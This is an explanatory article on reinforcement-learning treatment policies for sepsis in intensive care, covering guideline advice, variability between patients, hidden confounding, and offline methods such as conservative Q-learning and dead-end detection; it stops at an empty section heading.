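# Learned treatment policies in critical care: variable patient trajectories, predictability and clinical acceptance

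## Intensive care treatment as a sequence of decisions

A learned treatment policy is a rule, computed from the records of past patients, that maps a patient's current condition to a recommended treatment. In critical care, which treats people with failing organs, researchers derive such rules mostly with reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods for making a sequence of decisions whose result may show only at the end. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) counted 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. The best-known policy, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Intensive care units record a great deal about these patients every hour, yet two people with the same measurements can fare quite differently under the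 same treatment. That variability makes a policy hard to learn and test, and hard for clinicians to trust.

### Sepsis and septic shock

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. About 49 million cases and 13 million deaths occur each year, according to Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international treatment guideline for adults. In septic shock, the circulation also fails and the risk of death is higher. The blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive less oxygen than they need. Signs include mottled skin, confusion, low urine output and a raised blood level of lactate, a product of metabolism that builds up in shock. Intensive care staff grade organ failure with the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse.

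While antibiotics treat the infection, clinicians support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The fluid, normally a salt solution (a crystalloid), fills the vessels so that the heart can pump more with each beat. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice, and vasopressin, which acts on different receptors, is a common addition. Both fluid and vasopressors are harmful in excess. Fluid overload is associated with longer mechanical ventilation, worsening kidney injury and more deaths, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm and severely reduce blood flow to the fingers or gut.

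Clinicians cannot know in advance how much fluid a patient needs, so they give some, check the patient and decide again. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran at 51 sites in three countries, staff reassessed each patient at least hourly for the first six hours. They gave more fluid, in portions of 250 or 500 ml depending on the trial arm, when blood pressure, urine output or lactate indicated a need for it. Some signs respond faster than others. Capillary refill time, the seconds that colour takes to return to a fingertip after pressure, can change within ten minutes of a treatment, whereas trials that used lactate to guide treatment measured it every two hours. Fluid that helped at first may also have to be removed later. Prescott's panel suggests removing fluid once the acute phase has passed, with diuretics or, if those are not enough, by filtering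 the blood.

### Guideline advice and actual practice

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign is a joint project of the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. Its 69-member panel published the current guideline in March 2026, and SCCM's web edition, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, lists 129 statements. The table shows the main ones on fluids and vasopressors. A "strong" recommendation means that most or all patients would want the treatment; a "conditional" one means that most would, but a substantial proportion would not.

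| Decision | Advice in 2026 | Strength and certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First fluid | At least 30 ml of crystalloid per kg of body weight within 3 hours | Conditional, low |
| Order of treatment | Fluid first, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low; both at once may suit unstable shock | Conditional, very low |
| Target for mean arterial pressure | 65 mm Hg | Strong, moderate |
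| Same target from age 65 | 60 to 65 mm Hg | Conditional, low |
| Fluid after the first 30 ml/kg | Either a liberal or a restrictive strategy | Conditional, low |
| First vasopressor | Norepinephrine | Strong; high certainty against dopamine, low against epinephrine |
| Adding vasopressin | When norepinephrine doses are escalating | Conditional, moderate |

For a 70 kg person, 30 ml/kg is 2.1 litres. The 30 ml/kg recommendation is based on observational studies, and Prescott and colleagues know of no prospective study that compared different starting volumes. The European society's separate guideline suggests "up to" 30 ml/kg, whereas the first guideline treats that volume as a minimum.

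For fluid beyond that point, the panel pooled four randomised trials with 3,320 patients. Mortality was the same under liberal and restrictive strategies (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10), so the panel suggests either one, depending on the patient and the hospital's resources. A ratio of 1.00 could mean that the choice makes no difference to any patient, or equally that extra fluid helps some patients and harms about as many others. Developers of learned policies hope that the second explanation is true and that the records show which patients benefit and which are harmed.

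The advice on vasopressin does not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to start it. Of the panel's members, 85.1% add vasopressin as the norepinephrine dose rises, at a median of 0.3 micrograms per kg per minute (interquartile range 0.2 to 0.5). Prescott and colleagues compare this with the earlier start favoured in OVISS, a retrospective reinforcement learning study. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), who are panel members, write in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* that most of the panel's recommendations rest on low-quality evidence, and that a fixed fluid volume may not allow for differences between patients.

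With this much room for judgement, practice varies. *Resuscitation in the first 3 hours of sepsis induced hypotension* reports that only 56% of 977 patients at 34 academic centres in 2017 and 2018 received either the recommended fluid or a vasopressor within three hours. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a 30-day survey of emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand, found that treatment ranged from little fluid with early vasopressors to a lot of fluid with late vasopressors. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians read studies of artificial intelligence, also describes vasopressor use in septic shock as "highly variable".

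Part of this spread is good medicine, since sicker or heavier patients need different doses. *Effects of IV Fluid Restriction According to Standard Fluid Treatment Intensity* (Sivapalan, Kaas-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) tried to allow for that. It used the standard-care group of an earlier septic shock trial to train a model that predicted, from each patient's characteristics, how much fluid they would receive in 24 hours. The median difference was 118 ml below the prediction, but the middle half of patients ranged from 1.3 litres below to 1.7 litres above, and the extremes were 5.9 litres below and 11.8 litres above. Some of that variation must reflect patient characteristics that the model lacked, and the habits of particular doctors and units probably account for some of the rest.

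### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning puts this chain of decisions into a mathematical form, the Markov decision process. Its raw material is the trajectory, the time-ordered record of one patient's measurements, treatments and outcome. Researchers cut each trajectory into time steps, often of four hours or one hour, and describe every step with four things:

- the state s, which is what the record holds about the patient at that step, such as age, blood pressure, lactate and urine output;
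- the action a, the treatment that the clinician chose, for example a range of fluid volume together with a range of vasopressor dose;
- the transition probability p(s′ | s, a), the chance that a patient in state s who receives a will be in state s′ at the next step;
- the reward r, a number that scores the result.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can use more detail about the individual patient. The policy can be a table with one row per state or a neural network that takes the patient's measurements and returns an action.

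Two studies in their review show how much these elements can differ. Weng and colleagues, studying blood sugar in sepsis, compressed 128 variables into a state of 32 numbers, defined the action as one of 11 glucose ranges for the next hour, and gave a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Wang and colleagues recommended combinations drawn from 180 drug classes in 24-hour steps, with rewards of +15 for survival to discharge and −15 for death. The researchers chose all of these numbers, which physiology does not determine.

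The model also relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the recorded state contains everything needed to predict the next state. It therefore treats two patients with identical recorded states as the same case. If the state contains only current values, a patient who has been improving all night can be treated the same as one who has been getting steadily worse.

A treatment that looks good after an hour can look bad after a week, so the policy is chosen to maximise the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, an outcome three days (18 steps) away keeps about 83% of its value. With γ = 0.9 it keeps about 15%, so the policy is optimised mainly for the next day.

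The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best action at every later step. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the values at one step to the values at the next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ [ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ possible in s′. The value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best follow-up treatment, averaged over the states the patient may end up in. Q-learning, a classical algorithm, starts from arbitrary guesses for Q and corrects them with this equation until they converge. The policy is then to choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

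### A small example

Take a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no rewards in between and no discounting (γ = 1). A patient in septic shock has reached the last decision. Suppose that 80% of patients in this state survive if they get more norepinephrine and 70% if they get more fluid. The two values are:

- more norepinephrine: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × (−100) = 60
- more fluid: 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × (−100) = 40

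The policy picks norepinephrine. On this scale 20 points of value always equal 10 percentage points of survival.

Four hours earlier, the patient is in a state where one treatment leads with probability 0.75 to the state just described and with probability 0.25 to a worse one, where the best action is worth 20 (60% survival). The state just described is worth 60, because the Bellman equation assumes that the better drug will follow. The earlier treatment is therefore worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, or 75% survival. Repeating this calculation backwards from the end of a stay links the outcome to the decisions at its start.

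One in five patients who get the better treatment still dies, so a single patient's outcome cannot show whether the policy is right. The result also depends on the 80% and 70% survival rates, which in practice are estimates. If clinicians tended to give more fluid to sicker patients, the 70% partly reflects how sick those patients were, a bias epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

### Learning from stored records

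Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in settings where a program could practise. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, could try a bad move, lose and adjust without harming anyone. A program can't practise this way in an intensive care unit, because trying an action there means treating a patient with it to see what happens. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from stored records alone. The pattern of treatment that clinicians followed in those records is called the behaviour policy.

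A program that learns by trial and overestimates the value of an action will eventually take it, get poor results and lower the estimate. A program that learns only from past records can't correct itself this way. Suppose the records contain three patients who received a very high vasopressor dose in some state, and all three lived. The estimated value of that dose is then the highest possible, 100, and the maximum in the Bellman equation passes this overestimate back to every earlier state that leads there. Researchers often respond by restricting the policy to actions that clinicians took reasonably often. They then estimate how well the policy would have done using off-policy evaluation, which reuses the records of patients whose clinicians followed a different policy.

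Variation in practice is useful here because, if every clinician had treated a given patient state the same way, the records would contain no comparisons to learn from.

Most of the records come from two public databases. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, covers a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, has data on 43,000 critical care patients from 2001 to 2012, according to Liu and colleagues. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, consider the single centre and the age of the data limitations; the edition of MIMIC-IV they describe ends in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The eICU Collaborative Research Database is broader, with about 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 hospitals in the United States in 2014 and 2015. Researchers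 commonly develop a policy on one database and test it on the other. Both databases contain what staff charted during ordinary care, so a lactate value, for example, exists only for the hours in which somebody ordered the test.

### Prediction, recommendation and closed-loop control

Most machine learning in intensive care predicts what will happen to patients rather than recommending treatment. Early-warning systems, for example, estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate. One such system, eCART, used data from more than 250,000 hospitalisations to predict cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care. Hadweh and colleagues report that it separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than a conventional score did (0.85 against 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Researchers can check such a system by seeing which patients deteriorate.

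Knowing that a patient has a 40% chance of dying does not show whether another litre of fluid would raise or lower that risk, so a treatment recommendation needs more than a risk estimate. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with the transition formula given above. A fixed risk score leaves out the action a, while a system that supports treatment decisions has to compare futures under different actions. Such a system is harder to check, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and nobody observes the outcomes of the others.

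Closed-loop control takes the clinician out of individual dose changes. A closed-loop vasopressor pump reads the arterial pressure continuously and adjusts its infusion rate to hold the pressure near a target set by the clinician. Ventilators that adjust their own settings work on the same principle. The pump has a short-term goal, and a wrong adjustment shows in the blood pressure within minutes. A sepsis policy such as the AI Clinician aims at survival weeks later, so clinicians may never learn that a particular dose was wrong. The policy recommends a dose once per time step, and the clinician decides whether to give it.

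## Why patients' courses are hard to predict, in physiology and in theory

A sepsis policy that aims at survival weeks later depends on the Markov assumption. In symbols, the assumption is:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

Here t is the time step. The left side predicts the next state from the current state and treatment alone, while the right side uses everything since admission. If the two differ, the current state lacks information that helps predict the next one, and the patient's earlier course provides some of it.

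In sepsis, blood pressure, lactate and urine output reflect a patient's condition but leave out much of it, such as how leaky the vessels are or whether the antibiotics are working. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes the mathematical model for this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, a hidden state that satisfies the Markov assumption produces an observation o at each step, and the policy has access only to the observation. The data therefore reveal only part of what determines the patient's next state, and one observation is not enough to predict the next. The full history of observations and treatments, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), contains all the available information about the hidden state. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*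 (2026) models sepsis this way because the underlying disease process is hidden.

### Differences between patients

Sepsis is a syndrome, and patients with very different illnesses meet its definition. In *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) looked for groups among 20,189 cases at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. They applied a clustering algorithm, which groups similar patients without using their outcomes, to 29 variables from the first six hours in hospital. It produced four groups, or phenotypes, labelled alpha to delta. In *Clinical Subtype Trajectories in Sepsis Patients Admitted to the ICU*, Slim, van Amstel and colleagues (2024) assigned the same phenotypes to 2,416 admissions to two Dutch intensive care units and 10,745 admissions in MIMIC-IV.

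| Phenotype | Typical features | Share in Pennsylvania | Deaths within 28 days in Pennsylvania | Share in Dutch units | Share in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Least vasopressor use | 33% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Beta | Older, more chronic illness, kidney dysfunction | 27% | 13% | 3% | 22% |
| Gamma | More inflammation, lung dysfunction | 27% | 24% | 55% | 31% |
| Delta | Liver dysfunction, septic shock | 13% | 40% | 36% | 25% |

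The Pennsylvania patients were at the emergency department stage, which probably explains why more of them had the mild alpha type. But the mix of types also differs a great deal between the Dutch and MIMIC-IV patients, who were all in intensive care.

Seymour and colleagues also tested how much the mix of phenotypes affects treatment results. They resampled patients from three completed trials 10,000 times per scenario, varying only the phenotype proportions. One of the trials had found no benefit from early goal-directed therapy, a protocol of intensive early resuscitation. In the simulations, that trial's result ranged from a more than 33% chance of benefit to a more than 60% chance of harm, depending on the mix.

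The sepsis phenotypes are better at describing how ill patients are than at identifying who needs which treatment. Even their risk levels vary between cohorts. Early mortality in the alpha group was 20.8% in the trial that *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* analysed, compared with 5% to 16% in the original work.

Evidence conflicts on whether the response to fluid differs by sepsis phenotype. *A Multivariate Phenotypical Approach of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes an observational study of four other phenotypes, in which more fluid was associated with lower mortality in patients with multiple organ failure and higher mortality in patients whose main problem was neurological. But *Artificial Intelligence- and Machine Learning-Assisted Subphenotyping for Personalized Immunotherapy in Sepsis* reports that when researchers divided a cohort from the goal-directed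 therapy trial into five groups, they found no difference in outcome between high and low fluid volumes in any group. In the observational study, doctors chose the volumes for reasons that the researchers could only partly adjust for.

A more direct measure is fluid responsiveness, usually defined as a rise of at least 10% to 15% in cardiac output, the volume the heart pumps per minute, after a fluid bolus. *Fluid challenge in critically ill patients receiving haemodynamic monitoring* (Messina, Calabrò and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 124 studies with 6,086 patients. The median share of patients who responded was 52%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 44% to 62%.

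Routine measurements do not show which patients will respond to fluid. Kattan, Ospina-Tascón and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic assessment of fluid responsiveness during early septic shock resuscitation*, analysed ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of 424 patients in five Latin American countries. Staff tested responsiveness before each bolus, for instance by raising the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart. At the start they could classify 348 patients, of whom 242 (70%) responded. Responders and non-responders had almost the same median blood pressure (66 and 67 mm Hg), lactate (3.8 and 3.6 mmol/l), norepinephrine dose (0.22 and 0.21 micrograms per kg per minute) and SOFA score (10 and 9). Capillary refill time and central venous pressure did differ, but only by one second and 1 mm Hg.

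A policy that uses the usual variables would therefore assign patients to one state when the bedside test separates them into two groups. The patient's previous response to fluid would help to tell them apart, which violates the Markov assumption that the current state contains all the relevant information. Responding to fluid does not necessarily mean benefiting from it. Responders received a median of 1,500 ml in boluses over eight hours and non-responders none, yet 28-day mortality was similar (40% and 36%). Patients were not randomised to fluid within either group, so these figures do not show how fluid affected survival.

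### Changes over hours

Patients also switch between responding and not responding to fluid, often quickly. Of the patients in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK who responded at the start, only 40% still did two hours later, and only 13 patients did throughout the eight hours. *Time course of fluid responsiveness in sepsis* (Roger, Zieleskiewicz and colleagues, 2019) followed the response to a single 500 ml bolus given over ten minutes. According to the review *The time course of fluid responsiveness* (Castro, Kattan and colleagues, 2026), 53% of the patients in that study had responded at ten minutes, but only about half of those still met the definition at 30 minutes. About 6% of the initial non-responders had become responders by then, although variation in the ultrasound measurements may account for part of this.

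Patients' phenotypes also change. Slim and colleagues found that 40% of the Dutch patients still in intensive care on day 2 had changed phenotype since admission, as had 43% of those in MIMIC-IV. The overall mix stayed about the same, so averages would hide most of these changes. In the Dutch units, 23% of delta patients who had moved to gamma by day 2 died within 30 days, compared with 40% of those who stayed delta. A study cited in *Artificial Intelligence- and Machine Learning-Assisted Subphenotyping* found that about 45% of patients changed group within six hours of reaching the emergency department.

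Some of this unpredictability is measurement noise. Rademaker and colleagues measured biomarkers every eight hours in 345 patients with sepsis, and about a third changed subgroup at each interval. *Dynamic trajectories of sepsis-induced immunoparalysis* attributes the changes partly to real biological evolution and partly to measurement error and blurred boundaries between groups. Noise can mislead a learning algorithm because clinicians tend to act on bad readings. If a reading was low partly by chance, the next one will probably be higher whatever the clinician does, and the treatment will look effective in the records.

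The direction of change matters too. The same review gives the example of mHLA-DR, a marker of immune function. Two patients can have the same value on day 1 when one is at the low point before a rebound and the other is in a slow decline, so a single value is a poor guide to the next one.

### Delayed and interacting drug effects

Half of a crystalloid bolus leaves the blood vessels within about 20 to 30 minutes in healthy volunteers, and leaky vessels in sepsis may lose it faster. The fluid then stays in the tissues, where it can add to fluid overload days later. A patient state recorded at the end of a four-hour step may therefore show little of the bolus's benefit and none of its later harm. Unless the state includes the total fluid balance, a patient who has received six litres can look the same as one who has received two.

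The speed of infusion also affects whether patients respond to fluid. Castro and colleagues cite a small randomised trial that gave stable neurosurgical patients 4 ml of fluid per kg of body weight. When the fluid was infused over 10 minutes, 51.0% of patients responded, compared with 28.5% over 20 minutes. A meta-analysis found a smaller difference in the same direction, with 59.2% responding to infusions under 15 minutes and 49.9% to those of 30 minutes or more. Policies usually use the total volume per step, so a rapid bolus and a slow drip of the same volume count as the same action.

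Norepinephrine changes the effect of fluid because it narrows the veins and pushes blood back towards the heart, much as extra fluid would. Castro and colleagues note that a higher dose can therefore mask fluid responsiveness and that a lower dose may bring it back. A fluid bolus may thus have different effects in two patients with the same blood pressure, depending on how much norepinephrine each receives and whether the dose has been rising or falling.

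Steroids also interact with vasopressors. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews small physiological studies in which hydrocortisone strengthened the rise in blood pressure from norepinephrine, and a randomised crossover study in which it reduced the dose that patients needed. Many sepsis policies choose only fluid and vasopressor doses. If the state does not record that a patient started hydrocortisone six hours ago, the model may attribute the steroid's effect to norepinephrine. The larger steroid trials also show the risk of rewarding a quick response. In CORTICUS and ADRENAL, hydrocortisone reversed shock faster without lowering mortality. A policy rewarded for rising blood pressure would have learned to favour the drug in every patient.

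### Gaps in the record

Clinicians often do not record how a patient responded to a treatment. *Fluid management in sepsis* cites a survey of 311 units in which clinicians gave 42% of fluid challenges without any haemodynamic evaluation (checking measures of blood flow or filling). The records of those challenges may contain the volume given but not the response. Even in the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, which required staff to test whether patients responded to fluid, they could not establish this for 76 of 424 patients at the start.

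Researchers fill the gaps with estimates. Slim and colleagues kept any variable with less than 80% of its values missing at admission and imputed the missing values, predicting them from the recorded ones. The method assumes that data are "missing at random", meaning that the recorded data can explain which values are missing. That assumption fails if a doctor skipped a lactate test because the patient looked well, since the doctor's impression is not in the data. A state also often combines a blood pressure from the last minute with a lactate value from many hours ago, and a model that ignores the age of the value treats both as current.

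Other facts, such as the source of the infection, are hard to extract from hospital records. Among the 348 classified patients in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, the source was the abdomen in 36%, the lungs in 28% and the urinary tract in 22%. An abdominal infection may need surgery, and a patient with a newly drained abscess has different prospects from one with an undiscovered abscess, even if their vital signs match. Seymour and colleagues identified infection by a combination of antibiotics and a body fluid culture, and none of their 29 variables gave the source. To check whether the source explained the phenotypes, they used a drug trial in which independent reviewers had established it for each patient.

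Heart function is another example. Kattan and colleagues could not rule out that some non-responders had weakened hearts, because the trial did not assess heart function systematically. In all these cases the patient's earlier course contains clues, such as a fever that persists despite antibiotics or a blood pressure that did not rise after the last bolus.

### What a hidden difference costs

A hypothetical example shows how much survival a policy can lose in this way. Suppose all patients in one recorded state can either be given more fluid or not. Half belong to group A and half to group B, and nothing in the record distinguishes them.

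| Patients | Survival with fluid | Survival without fluid | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (half) | 90% | 70% | Fluid |
| Group B (half) | 50% | 75% | No fluid |
| All patients in the state | 70% | 72.5% | No fluid |

With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, giving fluid has an expected value of 40 and withholding it has an expected value of 45. The policy therefore withholds fluid from everyone, and 72.5% survive. If clinicians could match the treatment to the group, 82.5% would survive, the average of 90% and 75%. The policy therefore leads to 100 more deaths per 1,000 patients than matched treatment would, all of them in group A. More data would not help, because even with a million patients the average survival rates would still be 70% with fluid and 72.5% without.

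An imperfect test would recover part of the loss. Suppose a bedside test identifies the group correctly in 80% of patients, and clinicians follow it. Survival is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% in group A and 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% in group B, or 78% overall.

The calculation assumes that clinicians gave fluid without regard to the group. Suppose instead that the doctors had a reliable bedside test whose result never entered the database, and so gave fluid to group A but not group B. The records then show 90% survival with fluid and 75% without. A policy learned from them gives fluid to everyone, and survival falls from the doctors' 82.5% to 70%, whereas the expected rate from the records is 90%. Adjusting for recorded variables cannot remove this form of confounding by indication. The scenario is realistic, since doctors in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK gave or withheld boluses according to such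 a test.

### Distribution shift

The best single choice in the example depends on the mix of patients. Giving everyone fluid is better than giving no one fluid when group A makes up more than about 56% of patients. At a second hospital, where group A makes up 60%, fluid gives 74% survival and no fluid 72%. A policy learned at the first hospital would therefore recommend the wrong treatment at the second, even though each patient's physiology is the same.

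Distribution shift is a difference between the data a policy learned from and the cases it is used on. One measured example is the difference in phenotype shares between the Dutch units and MIMIC-IV. Shift also occurs over time. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* notes that the definition of sepsis changed during the years its data cover, and that the new one emphasises organ dysfunction over simple signs of infection. A patient who counted as a sepsis case at the start of the data might not count at the end.

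A policy can also cause the shift. If it recommends slightly less fluid and slightly more vasopressor than clinicians usually choose, the patient still resembles many patients in the records after one step. After a day of such choices, the patient may have a combination of fluid balance and vasopressor dose that hardly any recorded patient had, and the model's predictions are then extrapolations. Liu and colleagues add that prediction errors compound over long simulated courses.

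### States that carry history

An obvious remedy is to include the patient's full history in the state, since it contains the available information about the hidden state. Developers usually do this with a recurrent neural network, which processes the patient's record step by step and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. The encoder in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), a study mainly about how the length of the time step affects the policy, is trained to reconstruct the patient's current measurements from the summary and to predict the following measurements from the summary and the next treatment. A summary that works well for both tasks should have kept whatever part of the history helps with the prediction.

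Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, compared several such encoders on patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III and concluded that summaries built up step by step support effective policy learning. Simulations can measure the benefit of such summaries better, because the simulated patient's hidden state is known. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared algorithms with and without memory for dosing simulated cancer patients. All did well when given the full state. With incomplete and noisy observations, the algorithms with memory did much better, and those without it often lost their earlier gains later in training. However, the simulation models a different disease, and in real records nobody knows how much of the patient's state is hidden.

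In the fluid example, memory would help if the record included how each patient had responded to an earlier bolus. Often it doesn't, as suggested by the 42% of fluid challenges that were not evaluated, and a response from several hours ago may no longer hold. Another weakness is that the training tasks favour information that predicts the next measurements, which may not distinguish patients whom fluid helps from those it harms.

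Detailed histories also leave fewer comparable patients. Sepsis research commonly uses 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses per step, which gives 25³ = 15,625 possible treatment sequences over three steps. That is close to the number of sepsis stays in a typical MIMIC-III cohort, even without counting differences in patients' measurements. Grouping patients into a limited number of states avoids this problem but discards detail. Tao, Qin and colleagues object in *Delphi* that such clustering may lose patient-specific information and lead to one-size-fits-all treatment. Their system assigns each patient to a subgroup by failing organ at every step, and uses a separate map for each subgroup of how the variables influence one another.

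### Conservative Q-learning

Other methods address unfamiliar treatments. Take again a state in which three patients received a very high vasopressor dose and all three lived, so that the estimated value of that dose is 100. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method, adds a penalty for such estimates to the error that the algorithm minimises:

penalty = α × average over states of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) of the recorded actions ]

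The sum is over all actions a possible in state s, and the developers set the weight α. The first term in the brackets is close to the highest value of any action in that state, and the second is the average value of the actions clinicians took there. The penalty is therefore large when the model assigns a high value to a treatment that clinicians rarely chose.

Suppose that 97 of 100 patients in the state received the usual dose, with an estimated value of 60, and three received the high dose, with an estimated value of 100. The first term is almost exactly 100 and the second is 0.97 × 60 + 0.03 × 100 = 61.2, so the penalty is 38.8 × α. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to lower the estimate for the high dose. Because only three patients support that estimate, a moderate α is enough to bring it down to the level of the usual dose.

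The method cannot distinguish a good treatment that few doctors use from one that only appeared to work by chance. Tao and colleagues argue that such penalties can make a policy too cautious and block rare interventions that might work. According to *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), existing offline methods may also recommend treatment that is not intensive enough. In sepsis, a policy that avoids high doses because few patients received them could undertreat the sickest patients. α determines how cautious the policy is, and developers have to set it without trying the policy on new patients.

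CQL doesn't solve the fluid example either. If clinicians gave fluid to about half the patients, the data include many examples of both options. The penalty then draws the values of the two options closer together, but it doesn't distinguish group A from group B.

### Policies within the range of recorded care

CQL limits unfamiliar treatments but not unfamiliar patient states, and a series of ordinary doses can lead to an unusual state. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, try to control both. They first train a classifier, the "guardian", to classify whether a combination of state and treatment lies within the range of the recorded data. They then model how patients change from one step to the next and search for the policy with the highest reward in that model, under two restrictions. First, each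 combination that the guardian places outside the range adds a penalty, and the expected total must stay below a limit. Second, there are separate limits on time spent with blood oxygen saturation below 92% and with urine output below 0.5 ml per kg per hour.

Yan and colleagues tested the approach on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, with 13 variables in the state, four-hour steps and a reward of one divided by the SOFA score. They ran several algorithms with and without the guardian. Without it, the policies led to states far from the recorded ones, even with CQL. The guardian raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91% for CQL, and from almost zero to 55% for the main algorithm, which learns from the patient model. That algorithm had an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for the clinicians' treatment.

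Both mortality figures are projections from the records, and no patient received the policy's treatment. They are also far below the 30-day mortality of 20% that Slim and colleagues found among sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, so they should not be read as death rates to expect in a unit. The results also complicate the criticism that CQL can only imitate clinicians. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, CQL without the guardian had an estimated mortality of 4.9%, lower than the clinicians' figure. Adding the guardian, which keeps the policy closer to recorded care, raised the estimate to 5.5%.

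The paper also proves guarantees: with high probability, the policy stays within the recorded range for a set number of steps and is safe and close to optimal. How much they mean for this dataset depends on the error of the patient model. One term of the error bound is

√( log(1/δ) / (N × h²ⁿ⁺ᵐ) )

where N is the number of recorded state-treatment pairs, n the number of state variables, m the number of treatments and δ the accepted probability of failure. The width h determines how far apart two patients can be and still count as similar. With 13 variables and two treatments the exponent is 28. If the variables run from 0 to 1 and h is a generous 0.5, N would have to be about 268 million just to make N × h²⁸ equal to 1. The 18,923 stays, with at most 18 steps each, supply about 341,000. The proof therefore shows what would hold with vastly more data, and gives little assurance about a policy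 from one hospital's records.

The guarantees also assume that the 13 variables fully describe the patient's state. In the fluid example, the guardian would allow a policy that withholds fluid from everyone in that state, because doctors often withheld it there. A policy can stay within the range of recorded care at every step and still give each patient the treatment that suits the average one.

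### Medical dead-ends

An earlier approach looked for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a rescue state as one from which the patient will recover if the right treatment follows at every step. They reasoned that stored records are too limited to identify an optimal policy, but may contain enough deaths to show which treatments lead towards death.

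The method uses two value functions, both without discounting. The first, Q_D, has a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that remains possible after treatment a. If Q_D is −1 for every treatment, the state is a dead-end. The second, Q_R, has a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a check on the first. From Q_D follows a ceiling on how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

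π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If at least 80% of patients will die after a treatment, even with the best care, that treatment has a Q_D of −0.8, and a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. The rule leaves the clinician with the remaining options instead of naming a best treatment, much like later systems that recommend a set of acceptable treatments.

In records of patients with sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Their value functions also detected marked deterioration four to eight hours before clinicians visibly intervened. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the method by estimating the range of possible outcomes, so that a treatment with a small chance of disaster can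 be flagged even if its average result is acceptable. It used 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died, but only 167 of those deaths were in the test set.

Because neural networks tend to overestimate values, the method misses some dead-ends but raises fewer false alarms, and users can adjust its thresholds. A harder problem is that it cannot be established from patient records that no treatment would have worked. If every recorded patient in some state died, the state may be hopeless, but staff may also have stopped life-prolonging treatment, or the patients may have needed something outside the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in the 2023 study. A patient with an undrained abscess, for example, could be flagged as a dead-end when the right response is to call a surgeon. An alarm is therefore a reason to review the patient, but a poor basis for concluding that treatment is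 futile.

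## Computer experiments on how modelling choices change the recommendation

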